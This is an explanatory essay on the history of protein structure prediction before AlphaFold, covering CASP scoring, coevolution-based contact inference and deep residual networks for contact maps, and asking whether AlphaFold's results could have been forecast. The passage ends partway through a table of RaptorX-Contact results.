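# Whether AlphaFold could have been foreseen from coevolution and deep contact prediction

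## CASP, its scores, and what it would mean to foresee AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain. There are twenty standard kinds. Most chains fold into a definite shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. Christian Anfinsen's work, published in 1973, showed that the sequence determines the shape, so a program should in principle be able to compute the shape from the sequence alone. Prediction is useful because finding structures by experiment is slow and expensive. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) reports about 180,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, compared with roughly 200 million known protein sequences.

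AlphaFold is the name of two different systems that DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory, built to predict protein structures, so there were two results to foresee. In 2018, AlphaFold 1 came first in the hardest part of a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most proteins in the same test. DeepMind built the first system directly on ideas from the CASP community and the second largely on its own insights, as the CASP organisers point out in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

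Both systems predict a static structure, one set of coordinates for the atoms. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from the wider protein folding problem, which also includes the path the chain takes as it folds, how its shape adjusts to changing conditions, and which molecules it binds. Claims that AlphaFold 2 "solved" the problem concern static structures of single chains, as does the question of whether anyone could have foreseen it.

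### The blind test

CASP began in 1994 out of distrust of published prediction methods. Lupas and colleagues, who assessed the 2020 round, recall that in the early 1990s several methods looked very good in print but did poorly in real use. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictor already knew the structure. A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland therefore set up a test in which no predictor could know the answer in advance.

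Every two years, CASP's organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures are almost solved, or solved but not yet released, and post the sequences. Automatic servers get 72 hours to return a model, and other participants typically get three weeks. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the models with the experimental structures. Assessors may not enter the category they judge. In 2018, the first sequences went up on 1 May, the regular season ended on 31 July, and the results became public just before a conference in December.

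Targets fall into two main groups. For many proteins, a search of the archive finds a relative of known structure, called a template, whose framework the modeler can copy and adjust. Pearce and Zhang put the backbone error of such models at up to about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) when more than half of the residues are identical, and accuracy drops sharply below 30 percent identity. The other group, free modeling, covers targets for which a sequence search finds no template. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) describes free modeling as a test of predicting novel folds. That is slightly too strong, because the archive may well contain a similar fold that the sequence search misses, as the organisers' overview of the 2018 round points out (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

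Free modeling is the best category for judging new methods, because predictors have no known structure that is easy to copy. But the sample is small, with 38 free-modeling domains (parts of proteins that the assessors score separately) in 2016 and 31 such targets in 2018. The proteins also change each round, so a higher average score could simply mean easier proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found very little difference in the average difficulty of free-modeling targets across 2014, 2016 and 2018, so comparing those rounds is reasonably fair, though still noisy.

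### What a GDT_TS score means

The standard CASP score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It considers one backbone atom per residue, the alpha carbon, and asks how many of these atoms in the model lie close to their positions in the experimental structure. "Close" has four definitions: within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the mean of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a model places 30 percent of residues within 1 ångström, 50 percent within 2, 75 percent within 4 and 95 percent within 8. Its GDT_TS is 250 / 4, or 62.5.

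To calculate each percentage, a program has to lay the model over the experimental structure. It searches for the placement that brings the largest share of residues within the cutoff, as *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* (2025) explains. A model with a good core and one tail pointing in the wrong direction therefore loses points only for the tail. The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so the same tail can dominate it.

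A more or less random model scores near 20 (Kryshtafovych and colleagues give 20 to 30). Around 50, the overall fold is usually right: the helices and strands are in roughly the right places and connect in the right order. Around 70, the model is accurate both overall and locally, and above 80 more and more of the fine detail is correct. There is less agreement about what score matches experiment. In their 2021 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat about 90 as the practical ceiling, because experimental structures contain errors too, and equate it to a deviation of about 1.5 ångströms. Lupas and colleagues put equality with experiment at 95. The choice between 90 and 95 makes no difference to a judgment of the 2018 result, but it affects how many of the 2020 models count as experimental in quality.

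The importance of a ten-point gain depends on where it falls on this scale. Going from 45 to 55 typically turns a wrong fold into a right one, but going from 60 to 70 does not. A forecast of "ten more points" is therefore not enough to predict whether biologists will get many more correct folds. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful model. AlQuraishi notes that a model with a good global fit can still have serious local errors, for example in the arrangement of atoms at an enzyme's active site, which may be the part a drug designer needs.

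The organisers' charts plot the score of the best model that any group submitted for each target, whereas AlQuraishi's chart plots the mean score of a single top group. On the same targets, the first measure must be at least as high as the second, because the best model can come from a different group each time. Combining the two in one trend would therefore create a false jump.

### Contacts and how precise they are

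Much of the progress before AlphaFold shows up in a different score, because methods at the time predicted contacts first and then built the structure. Two residues are in contact if their beta carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains, are less than 8 ångströms apart. (Glycine has no beta carbon, so its alpha carbon is used instead.) *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) defines a contact as long-range if at least 24 positions separate the two residues along the chain. A contact between residues 10 and 120 gives much more information about how the chain bends back on itself than a contact between neighbours in the chain, which are close together whatever the fold.

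Assessors rank a method's predicted pairs of residues by confidence and usually judge only the top L/5, where L is the number of residues in the protein. Contact precision is the share of those pairs that are in contact. For a protein of 150 residues, the top L/5 is 30 pairs, and if 14 of them are in contact, the precision is 14/30, or 47 percent.

This measure covers only a small share of a protein's contacts. Schaarschmidt and colleagues count between one and two medium- and long-range contacts per residue, or 150 to 300 in a protein of 150 residues. Thirty correct pairs are at most a fifth of those. The pairs may also bunch together. For one target in 2016, two methods both had 94 percent precision on a somewhat longer list, but one spread its pairs over the whole protein while the other's clustered in three regions and left the rest of the chain much less constrained. So a given rise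 in contact precision does not produce a fixed gain in GDT_TS, and anyone who wanted to forecast structures from contacts had to guess how large the gain would be.

### Alignments and alignment depth

Contact prediction starts from a multiple sequence alignment. A program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein, mostly from other species, and writes their sequences in rows so that each column holds the residues at the same position in the family's shared structure. If two columns tend to change together, the residues at those positions often touch.

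Alignment depth measures how much such material there is. Researchers compute an effective number of sequences, Neff, in which close copies count roughly as one, because the human and chimpanzee versions of a protein, for example, are often nearly the same and the second adds hardly any information. For the 2018 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues set the cutoff for close copies at 90 percent identity and required each sequence to cover at least 60 percent of the target. They then divided Neff by the length of the protein, because a longer protein has more pairs of positions to evaluate. If 2,000 relatives of a 150-residue protein reduce to 300 effective sequences, the normalised depth is 300/150, or 2.

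The results of one 2016 contact predictor show roughly how much alignment depth mattered. *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* lists precision next to Neff, the effective number of sequences in the alignment, for each free-modeling domain. Precision was 4 percent for a domain with a Neff of 1 (essentially no relatives) and 100 percent for one with a Neff of 952. But the relation is loose, since a domain with a Neff of only 7 reached 95 percent and another with a Neff of 1,023 reached only 43 percent. The median free-modeling domain had a Neff of just 42, so the typical hard target had fewer related sequences than the method needed.

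Depth also grows without anyone improving a method. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* points out that Neff depends on the size of the sequence database, and these databases were growing exponentially. AlQuraishi thought in 2019 that this growth alone virtually guaranteed further gains. Some improvement was therefore very likely at any point in the decade, and a forecast deserves credit only for what it claimed beyond that.

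### Four questions and three dates

"Could anyone have foreseen AlphaFold?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

The question of direction is whether a well-informed reader could tell that combining coevolution with deep networks would raise accuracy on hard targets. Shortly before the 2018 round, CASP's web page expressed hope for "even more spectacular progress in conventional modeling", building on the previous round and especially on contact prediction. That statement turned out to be right about direction, but it contained no number.

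Size is the predicted score, such as the mean GDT_TS on free-modeling targets or the share of targets with a correct fold. It has to be specific enough that the result could have contradicted it. Date is the CASP round in which scores reach that level. Someone who expected the 2018 scores to arrive in 2024 had the direction and size right but the date wrong by six years, and would have planned a laboratory's work around the wrong date.

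The last question is who would build AlphaFold. DeepMind had never entered CASP before 2018, and the groups that led the field were academic. In 2021, Kryshtafovych and colleagues pointed to the company's unmatched expertise in deep learning and to a team larger than a typical academic group. They also noted that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power, but split among competing laboratories. Charts of contact precision show none of this, so predicting the developer required looking at firms and their research interests.

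For all four, "foreseeable" should mean that the evidence available at the time would have made the outcome look likely to a careful reader. It is not enough that somebody guessed right or that nobody could rule the outcome out.

The evidence available to a forecaster depends on the date of the forecast. Three dates make sense, each at the end of a CASP year, when the scores had just come out. At the end of 2014, after CASP11, the 2018 result was four years away and the 2020 result six. At the end of 2016, after CASP12, they were two and four years away. At the end of 2018, after CASP13, forecasters knew how AlphaFold 1 had done, and only the 2020 result, two years away, was left to predict.

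A forecast can use only what was public on its date. Participants discussed the 2016 contact scores at the CASP meeting, but Schaarschmidt and colleagues did not submit their paper analysing them until July 2017, and the journal accepted it that October. The paper can therefore support a forecast from early 2018 but not one from December 2016. Similarly, DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 1 at the December 2018 conference and published the full details many months later.

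Hindsight does the most harm when we choose which evidence to consider. CASP guards against postdiction by withholding the answer, but someone looking back at 2014 from today already knows it. That person also knows which papers mattered, so they pick out coevolution and residual networks from a crowded field, see them as pointing straight to AlphaFold, and overlook the alternatives that experts took seriously. In 2008, for example, CASP introduced a category for refining rough models, on the premise that methods based on sequence and structure data would eventually hit a limit and that only physics, or something close to it, could bring a model to atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the premise was apparently wrong. But it was still the basis of a CASP category in 2014 and 2016, so a forecaster at either date would have had good reason to give it weight.

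## How coevolution reveals which residues touch

Two residues that touch in the folded protein have to fit each other. Suppose a bulky residue and a small one lie side by side in the protein's core. If a mutation replaces the small one with something bigger, the pair no longer fits and the fold becomes less stable, but a later mutation that shrinks the bulky one can restore the fit. Similarly, a positive charge beside a negative one helps hold the fold together, so a protein that loses one charge may do better if the other changes too. *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* describes such paired changes as compensatory mutations. They are why two columns of an alignment can vary together.

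Ovchinnikov (2017), in *Protein structure determination using evolutionary information*, traces the discovery of this pattern to the 1960s, when H. W. Wyckoff mapped the differences between rat and bovine ribonuclease onto the enzyme's structure and saw a spatial relationship between pairs of substitutions. It took another four decades for biologists to work out an unknown structure from paired changes.

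### Why the statistics of the 1990s failed

Several groups tried it in the 1990s. A common statistic was mutual information, which measures how much one column of the alignment tells you about another. Write f_i(a) for the share of sequences with residue a in column i, and f_ij(a,b) for the share with a in column i and b in column j. Then

MI(i,j) = Σ f_ij(a,b) ln [ f_ij(a,b) / (f_i(a) f_j(b)) ]

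where the sum runs over all combinations of residues. Suppose column i holds lysine in half the sequences and glutamate in the other half, and so does column j. If the two columns vary independently, each of the four combinations has a share of 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. If lysine in one column always goes with glutamate in the other, two combinations have a share of 0.5 each and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69.

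The formula's main weakness is that it treats each pair of columns separately. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A varies with B and B varies with C, so A also varies with C, even if the two are at opposite ends of the protein. Contacts form a network through the whole fold, so there are many such indirect correlations. There are also far more pairs that could produce a false signal than a true one. A protein of 150 residues has 11,175 pairs of positions but only 150 to 300 medium- and long-range contacts.

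Like indirect correlation, shared ancestry can make positions correlate when they don't touch. Related species inherit many residues together, so if two branches of a family happened to differ at two such positions long ago, thousands of their descendants will show the correlation. Two positions may also change together because both help bind another molecule. In a small alignment, some columns will correlate by chance.

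Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) found in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* that the residue pairs with the highest mutual information often weren't in contact and clustered in a few regions of the protein. Folding proteins from these pairs produced no reasonable structure for any family they tested. Statistical coupling analysis, another pair-by-pair method from the 1990s, failed in the same way.

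### A model of the whole sequence

The remedy is to fit one statistical model to all the columns at once, and to include a direct link between two positions only where the other links cannot explain their correlation. The model gives a probability to every possible sequence a_1, …, a_L of the family:

P(a_1, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp [ Σ_i h_i(a_i) + Σ_{i<j} e_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

The h terms, called fields, describe how strongly each amino acid is favored at a position on its own. If position 40 is nearly always glycine, its field for glycine is high. The e terms, called couplings, describe how strongly combinations of amino acids at two positions are favored. If lysine at position 10 occurs with glutamate at position 120 more often than the rest of the model predicts, the coupling for that combination is positive. Each position has 21 possible states, the twenty amino acids and a gap. Z is the number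 that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a Potts model, which physicists use for interacting particles that can each be in one of several states.

The formula above comes from choosing the model with the highest entropy among the many that reproduce the observed frequencies of single residues and of pairs. Researchers choose this model because it spreads probability as evenly as the frequencies allow and so assumes nothing else about the family. In such a model, A and C can correlate strongly even when the coupling between them is zero, because the A–B and B–C couplings account for the correlation. Ranking pairs by coupling therefore removes most of the indirect signal.

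Alan Lapedes and colleagues proposed such a model for proteins in 1998, but the work was largely forgotten for a decade. AlQuraishi notes that they could only validate it in simulation, because large sequence families did not yet exist. Ovchinnikov adds that computing Z exactly was another obstacle, because it requires summing a term for every possible sequence, or about 10^198 terms for 150 positions with 21 states each.

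### Three residues and an inverse matrix

One way to avoid computing Z is to treat the residues as numerical variables with a bell-shaped distribution. The couplings then come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of variables varies together.

An example with three positions shows why the inverse helps. Suppose each position has one number per sequence, such as the size of its residue. A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. The correlation is 0.6 for both touching pairs. If A and C are linked only through B, their correlation is the product, 0.36. For three variables, the entry of the inverse matrix for any pair is the product of the other two correlations minus the pair's own correlation, all divided by the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 0.4096 here.

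| Pair | Correlation | Calculation | Entry in the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | (0.36 × 0.60 − 0.60) / 0.4096 | −0.94 |
| B–C | 0.60 | (0.60 × 0.36 − 0.60) / 0.4096 | −0.94 |
| A–C | 0.36 | (0.60 × 0.60 − 0.36) / 0.4096 | 0 |

Reversing the sign of these entries gives the couplings, which are strong for the two contacts and zero for the false pair. If A and C did touch, and their correlation were also 0.6, their entry would be −0.68, and the resulting coupling of 0.68 would reveal the contact.

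The cancellation only works if the correlations are accurate. With 100 independent sequences, a true correlation of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a measured value of 0.45 would not be unusual. The A–C entry would then be −0.22 instead of zero. One such error does little harm, but many can occur in a protein with 11,175 pairs. With 10,000 sequences the standard error falls to about 0.009, which is the basic reason coevolution methods need deep alignments.

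Real residues are categories, so each position needs 20 variables, one for each state except the last, which the others determine. The covariance between residue a at position i and residue b at position j is f_ij(a,b) − f_i(a) f_j(b). For 150 positions, the covariance matrix is 3,000 by 3,000. With fewer than about 3,000 sequences it has no inverse, so researchers add artificial counts or a penalty on large couplings to make the calculation possible. Each pair of positions then has a 20 by 20 block of couplings, which researchers must reduce to one score. Marks and colleagues used "direct information", which has the same formula as mutual information but replaces the observed pair frequencies with the frequencies that the direct coupling alone would produce.

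### From six links to 131 families

The approach became known as direct coupling analysis. In 2009, Martin Weigt and colleagues applied it to a sensor kinase and a response regulator, two bacterial proteins that bind each other to pass on a signal. They estimated the couplings with message passing, an iterative approximation, and predicted six links between the proteins. According to *Correlated mutations via regularized multinomial regression*, all six linked residues that were close together in the crystal structure. This was a small test, but the alignment was unusually good because bacteria have many copies of this pair.

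In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue coevolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011) replaced message passing with matrix inversion, which ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and made it practical to test 131 large domain families. For most of the domains, the predicted contacts reproduced the overall pattern of the true contact map. The researchers concluded that such contacts could guide structure prediction even without a template, if the protein had many relatives.

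Some strong couplings still linked residues that were far apart in the known structure. Anishchenko and colleagues (2017), in *Origins of coevolution between residues distant in protein 3D structures*, traced almost all of them to direct physical contact in at least one biologically relevant conformation in the family. If a protein switches between two shapes, its alignment reflects contacts from both. This supports the theory that coevolving residues touch, but it makes building a single structure harder.

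In 2012, David Jones's group at University College London published PSICOV, which also inverts the covariance matrix. Most pairs of residues don't touch, so PSICOV adds a penalty that pushes most entries of the inverse to exactly zero. The group tested it on 150 protein families, which later became a standard benchmark.

### Folding proteins from inferred contacts

Work with contacts from known structures had already suggested that a few correct contacts could determine a protein's fold. Ovchinnikov cites a 1997 result that one contact for every seven residues could be enough, and a later result, from a 2012 CASP experiment, that one correct contact for every twelve residues gives the right overall fold. For a protein of 150 residues, that is about 13 contacts. But those contacts were all correct, and nobody knew how well folding would work if some were wrong.

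Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called EVfold. They took 15 proteins of known structure, from 48 to 258 residues long, with families of 2,000 to 72,000 sequences. For each protein they computed the couplings, turned the strongest into distance constraints, and added a prediction of where the helices and strands lay. They then folded an extended chain with software that laboratories use to build structures from nuclear magnetic resonance data. They used no templates or fragments from known structures. They generated 400 to 560 candidate models for each protein and ranked them by general geometric rules, such as the direction in which helices twist, without consulting the protein's known structure.

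For 12 of the 15 proteins, the top-ranked model had an error of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least three quarters of the residues. The best case was Ras, a human signalling protein of 161 residues, with an error of 3.5 ångströms over its full length. The worst was a spectrin domain, for which the model fitted only 47 of 108 residues. Marks and colleagues thought 11 of the 15 models would count as excellent for proteins of this size predicted without a template.

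That reading is generous, because only seven of the top-ranked models in their table had a TM-score above 0.5. The TM-score measures similarity from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 usually mean the right fold. For the RNA-binding domain of the protein ELAV4, one of the three they chose to illustrate, GDT_TS was 54.6, just above the level at which a fold is usually right. So EVfold could find the fold of a medium-sized protein from sequences alone, which was new, but it did so for only about half of a favourable sample.

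The method worked even when 30 to 50 percent of the contacts were false, and it needed about 0.5 to 0.75 constraints per residue. A higher share of correct contacts did not always produce a better model. Thioredoxin had a lower share than a lectin domain and still folded better. The spread of the contacts along the chain correlated well with accuracy.

Marks and colleagues also asked how early their method could have worked. They reran it on 20 archived releases of the Pfam database of protein families, going back 13 years. For the bacterial protein CheY, the error was already 3.3 ångströms with the 600 sequences available in 1999. For ribonuclease H, it fell to 4 ångströms only around 2008 or 2009, with some 5,000 to 6,000 sequences. For Ras, it fell below 4 ångströms in 2002, rose as the database grew, and reached 2.5 in 2009. These dates are probably too early, because the comparison used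 the best of 400 candidates, which can't be identified without knowing the true structure. Still, the results support the view that many families lacked only enough sequences, and that progress in sequencing did much to determine when the method could work.

### How many sequences, and for which families

The next improvement came from a better way to fit the same model. GREMLIN, a program first published in 2011, avoids both Z and the bell-shaped approximation. For each position in each sequence, it computes how probable the actual residue is given all the other residues in that sequence:

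P(a_i | the rest) = exp [ h_i(a_i) + Σ_j e_ij(a_i, a_j) ] / Σ_c exp [ h_i(c) + Σ_j e_ij(c, a_j) ]

The sum in the denominator has 21 terms instead of 10^198. GREMLIN adjusts the fields and couplings to make these probabilities jointly as high as possible, with a penalty that keeps weakly supported couplings small. According to Ovchinnikov, who worked on the program, the matrix methods raised accuracy on the top L/2 contacts by about 10 percent over corrected mutual information, and GREMLIN raised it by another 10 percent.

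Kamisetty, Ovchinnikov and Baker (2013), in *Assessing the utility of coevolution-based residue-residue contact predictions*, then asked how often predicted contacts would help in predicting structure. They found that contacts were likely to be accurate when the alignment had more than five sequences per residue, after removal of near-copies at 90 percent identity. A protein of 150 residues would therefore need more than 750 sequences. But experimenters have usually studied families that large, so a relative of known structure is often available as a template, and the contacts then add little. Only 422 of the roughly 12,000 well-characterised families in Pfam at the time, about 3.5 percent, had enough sequences and no sufficiently close template.

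For a forecaster at the end of 2014, that figure is probably the most sobering in this literature, because the method worked but could be used in very few cases.

### Sequences from soil and seawater

Metagenomics increased the supply of protein sequences. Researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, rather than growing one organism and sequencing it. The samples contain genes from huge numbers of microbes that nobody has cultured, and many of these genes belong to known protein families.

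Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, measured how much this helped structure prediction. They started from 14,849 Pfam families, of which 5,211 had no structural information, even from a distant relative. To find out how many sequences a good model needs, they took 27 large families of known structure, deleted part of each alignment, and built models with Rosetta, the structure prediction program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. They measured depth by Nf, the number of sequence clusters at 80 percent identity divided by the square root of the protein's length. Models had the right fold on average once Nf reached 16, and at 64 they were about as good as typical models built from a template. For a protein of 150 residues, those values correspond to 196 and 784 clusters. The second number is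 close to the 2013 threshold of 750, although the two studies counted differently.

Adding metagenomic sequences to the standard sequence database raised the number of families that reached an Nf of at least 64 from 392 to 1,297 of the 5,211, or from 8 to 25 percent. The share that reached an Nf of at least 32 rose from 16 to 33 percent, and some families grew a hundredfold.

Families with enough sequences did not always yield a structure. Ovchinnikov and colleagues built models for the 921 families that also had enough long-range contacts, and their calculations converged on a confident answer for 614. Of these, 137 had folds that did not match anything in the Protein Data Bank. In a check on 81 recently solved domains, the calculations converged for only 42, but 38 of those had a TM-score above 0.6, so convergence usually indicated a good model.

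The same laboratory had also published models for 58 large protein families in 2015, and experimenters had since solved structures from six of them. All six models were close to the experimental structures, with TM-scores of about 0.7 or higher. Because these were real predictions, they are better evidence than any benchmark of known structures, though there were only six and all came from large families.

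Ovchinnikov and colleagues then extrapolated from the growth of the databases and expected that in several years most families would have enough sequences for accurate modeling. They said the main limitation was that most of the sequences came from bacteria and other prokaryotes, so families found only in animals or plants would benefit later, once more genomes from fungi and other simple eukaryotes were available.

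Later work suggests that the growth was real but brought diminishing returns. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Fueling ab initio folding with marine metagenomics*, added 97 million genes from the ocean and modelled 27 more families, 20 of them with a reliable predicted fold. *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* reports that a later effort with 4.25 billion sequences from four environments yielded structures for 1,044 proteins in Pfam. It also warns that more sequences usually do not lead to more structures. For example, more genes from gut bacteria do not help to model a family that gut bacteria lack.

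### What a forecaster could take from this

By the end of 2014, a careful reader could be confident that alignments contain enough information to determine many folds, that accuracy rises with alignment depth, and that the supply of sequences was growing fast. Together, these findings make a strong case for further progress on hard targets. The metagenome results would have strengthened that case, but they appeared on 20 January 2017, just too late for a forecast made at the end of 2016.

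The size of the progress was much harder to judge, because researchers had tested their methods mainly on proteins well suited to those methods. In *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information*, the 2015 study with the 58 families, about a third of the chains of known structure had more than ten sequences per residue. Among families of unknown structure, only 8 percent reached an Nf of 64 before metagenomics, even though that threshold is easier to meet for chains of that length. A benchmark drawn from known structures therefore makes the proteins that need predicting look easier than they are. The gap also appears in blind results. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* (Kosciolek and Jones, 2015) reports an average precision of 27 percent on 40 CASP11 domains with a median of about 40 effective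 sequences.

The early forecasts were too optimistic about timing. In 2011, Marks and colleagues expected useful predicted structures for thousands of families in the near future. Five years later, Ovchinnikov and colleagues had predicted structures for 614 families without a known structure, and they needed metagenomic sequences to do it.

The method studies did not point to the accuracy AlphaFold reached in 2020 either. Even when Marks and colleagues gave their folding procedure perfect contacts from the experimental structure, the error did not fall below about 2 ångströms. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an error of about 1.5 ångströms. The researchers expected that better refinement could reduce the error further, but their results did not show by how much.

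If the median free-modeling domain of 2016, with 42 effective sequences, was 150 residues long, it needed nearly five times as many sequences for the right fold and almost 19 times as many for a model of template quality. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the studies cluster sequences differently. Growth in metagenomic databases could supply enough sequences for some bacterial families, but not for most targets within two years. Anyone who expected a large jump by 2018 therefore had to expect a method that could find contacts with far fewer sequences, and neural networks trained to refine the couplings were the obvious candidate.

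## Deep residual networks for contact maps, 2016 to 2018

Neural networks were refining couplings before 2016. The leading example, from David Jones's group, was *MetaPSICOV* (Jones, Singh and colleagues, 2014), which fed a small network 672 numbers for each pair of residues. Six compare the two alignment columns, including scores from three coupling programs: PSICOV, a second program that uses a plainer matrix inversion, and CCMpred, which quickly fits the Potts model in much the same way as GREMLIN. Another 621 describe the residues near the pair along the chain, such as which amino acids occur there and whether they probably form a helix or a strand. The rest give the pair's separation along the chain and properties of the whole alignment, including its depth. The network can therefore rely on couplings when the alignment is deep and on the other inputs when it is shallow.

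This first network predicts each pair separately. A second network then takes the first one's predictions in an 11-by-11 window of pairs and revises the one in the middle. On the 150 protein families of the PSICOV benchmark, long-range precision over the top L pairs was 39 percent for CCMpred, 47 percent for the first network and 54 percent after the second. So even in such a small window, the predictions around a pair contained information about it.

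In 2014, though, this improvement looked modest. Some of the extra correct contacts were right beside others and added little information about the fold, and MetaPSICOV's lead shrank when Jones and colleagues excluded such neighbours. *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction*, a 2016 study of 3,458 proteins, found that at least half of the top L predicted contacts were correct for 68 percent of the proteins with MetaPSICOV and 63.5 percent with CCMpred.

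### The contact map as an image

A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column for each residue, in which a cell is dark if its two residues touch. Folded proteins produce typical patterns. Two strands side by side make a diagonal line of dark cells, and two packed helices make a checkerboard with spots three or four positions apart, because only one side of each helix faces the other. Coupling programs don't use these patterns. Someone who has seen many contact maps would distrust an isolated dark cell and suspect that a gap in a diagonal line is a contact the program missed.

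Convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising images, can learn such patterns from examples. Each layer slides a small filter over the grid and computes a new value for every cell from the cells under the filter. With a three-by-three filter, one layer uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours, but each further layer extends the reach by one cell in every direction. MetaPSICOV's window reached five positions, whereas after 60 layers the prediction for a pair can depend on cells up to 60 positions away, which is much of the map for a protein of 150 residues.

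Very deep networks used to be hard to train. Training works backwards from the error at the output, and the correction tends to get lost on its way through dozens of layers. Residual networks, which computer vision researchers introduced in December 2015, solve this by adding each block's result to its input:

X_(l+1) = X_l + f(X_l)

Here X_l is the grid of values that enters block l, and f is the transformation that the block learns. If a block isn't useful, f can stay near zero and the values pass through nearly unchanged. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains that the sum also gives the correction a direct path back to the early layers.

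At the end of 2014, a forecaster could have known about coupling analysis and neural networks for predicting contacts, but not about the architecture that would make very deep networks practical. That November, *Improved Contact Predictions Using the Recognition of Protein Like Contact Patterns* introduced PconsC2, a five-layer method that used contact patterns.

### The network from Xu's group

Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago applied residual networks to contact prediction within a year. They posted *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2016) as a preprint in September 2016, and the journal version by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) appeared on 5 January 2017. Their web server is called RaptorX-Contact.

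The method uses two residual networks in sequence. The first works along the chain and takes 26 numbers for each residue: the frequencies of the 20 amino acids in that column of the alignment, and predictions of the local structure and of how exposed the residue is to water. Its six layers summarise the surroundings of each residue. For each pair of residues i and j, the program joins the summaries for i, j and the residue halfway between them. It then adds the pair's CCMpred coupling, its mutual information and a statistical estimate of how readily the two amino acids attract each other. The second network treats the result as an image and passes it through about 60 layers. A final step turns the output into contact probabilities for all pairs at once.

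Wang and colleagues trained the method on 6,767 proteins of known structure, no two of which shared more than 25 percent of their residues. Fewer than 2 percent of the pairs in a protein are contacts, so a network that always predicted "no contact" would be more than 98 percent accurate but useless. The group therefore weighted contacts more heavily, so that together they counted about an eighth as much as all the non-contacts. If exactly 2 percent of pairs were contacts, each contact would count about six times as much as a non-contact.

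The couplings remained essential. When the group left out the CCMpred scores, precision over the top L/10 pairs fell by about 15 percentage points for ordinary soluble proteins, and by more for membrane proteins. *DESTINI*, a 2019 paper about a similar network, reports that using only couplings gave about 82 percent of the precision achieved with all the inputs. Compared with CCMpred, that network filled in contacts between helices and strands and removed isolated false ones. The new networks thus built on coevolution analysis, and their gains were in addition to any from better alignments.

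### How much the predictions improved

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on four sets of proteins. The table gives long-range precision over the top L pairs, a harder test than the usual top L/5.

| Test set | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | RaptorX-Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 families from the PSICOV benchmark | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 105 proteins from CASP11 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 76 hard CAMEO proteins | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
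| 398 membrane proteins | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Across the 579 proteins in the last three sets, CCMpred averaged 0.21, MetaPSICOV 0.30 and RaptorX-Contact 0.47. RaptorX-Contact's lead over MetaPSICOV was almost twice MetaPSICOV's lead over CCMpred.

The group then built structures from each method's contacts with the same simple procedure, without templates, fragments or an energy function. Counting the best of five models, RaptorX-Contact's contacts gave a correct fold (a TM-score above 0.6) for 203 of the 579 proteins, compared with 79 for MetaPSICOV's and 62 for CCMpred's. With the more common threshold of 0.5, RaptorX-Contact's total rises to 299, about half of the proteins. Average quality rose less sharply. For the CASP11 proteins, the mean TM-score of the top-ranked model rose from 0.38 with MetaPSICOV to 0.52 with RaptorX-Contact, so many models had only just passed the 0.5 threshold.

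Most hard CASP targets had few related sequences, so the network's performance on such proteins was especially important. Of the 579 proteins, 219 had at most 500 effective sequences (counted here at 70 percent identity). On these, the network's mean TM-scores were between 0.37 and 0.43 in the three sets, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for MetaPSICOV and 0.21 to 0.24 for CCMpred. The best of five models reached 0.5 for 72 of the 219. This was a big gain where pure coupling analysis had failed, though two thirds of these proteins still didn't get a correct fold.

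### New folds in a weekly blind test

All of these proteins had known structures by the time the group ran its tests. Better evidence comes from CAMEO, an automatic blind test that sends new sequences to web servers every week and scores the models they return. From 3 September to 31 October 2016, CAMEO released 41 hard targets. RaptorX-Contact's precision over the top L long-range pairs was 46 percent, compared with 30 percent for MetaPSICOV and 17 percent for CCMpred. RaptorX-Contact predicted a correct fold, at the 0.5 threshold, for 28 of the 41 targets.

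Wang and colleagues picked out six proteins with new folds from that autumn, two of them released after the end of October:

| Protein | Residues | Effective sequences | RaptorX-Contact, TM-score | Best other server, TM-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nc8A | 182 | 250 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5dcjA | 125 | 180 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
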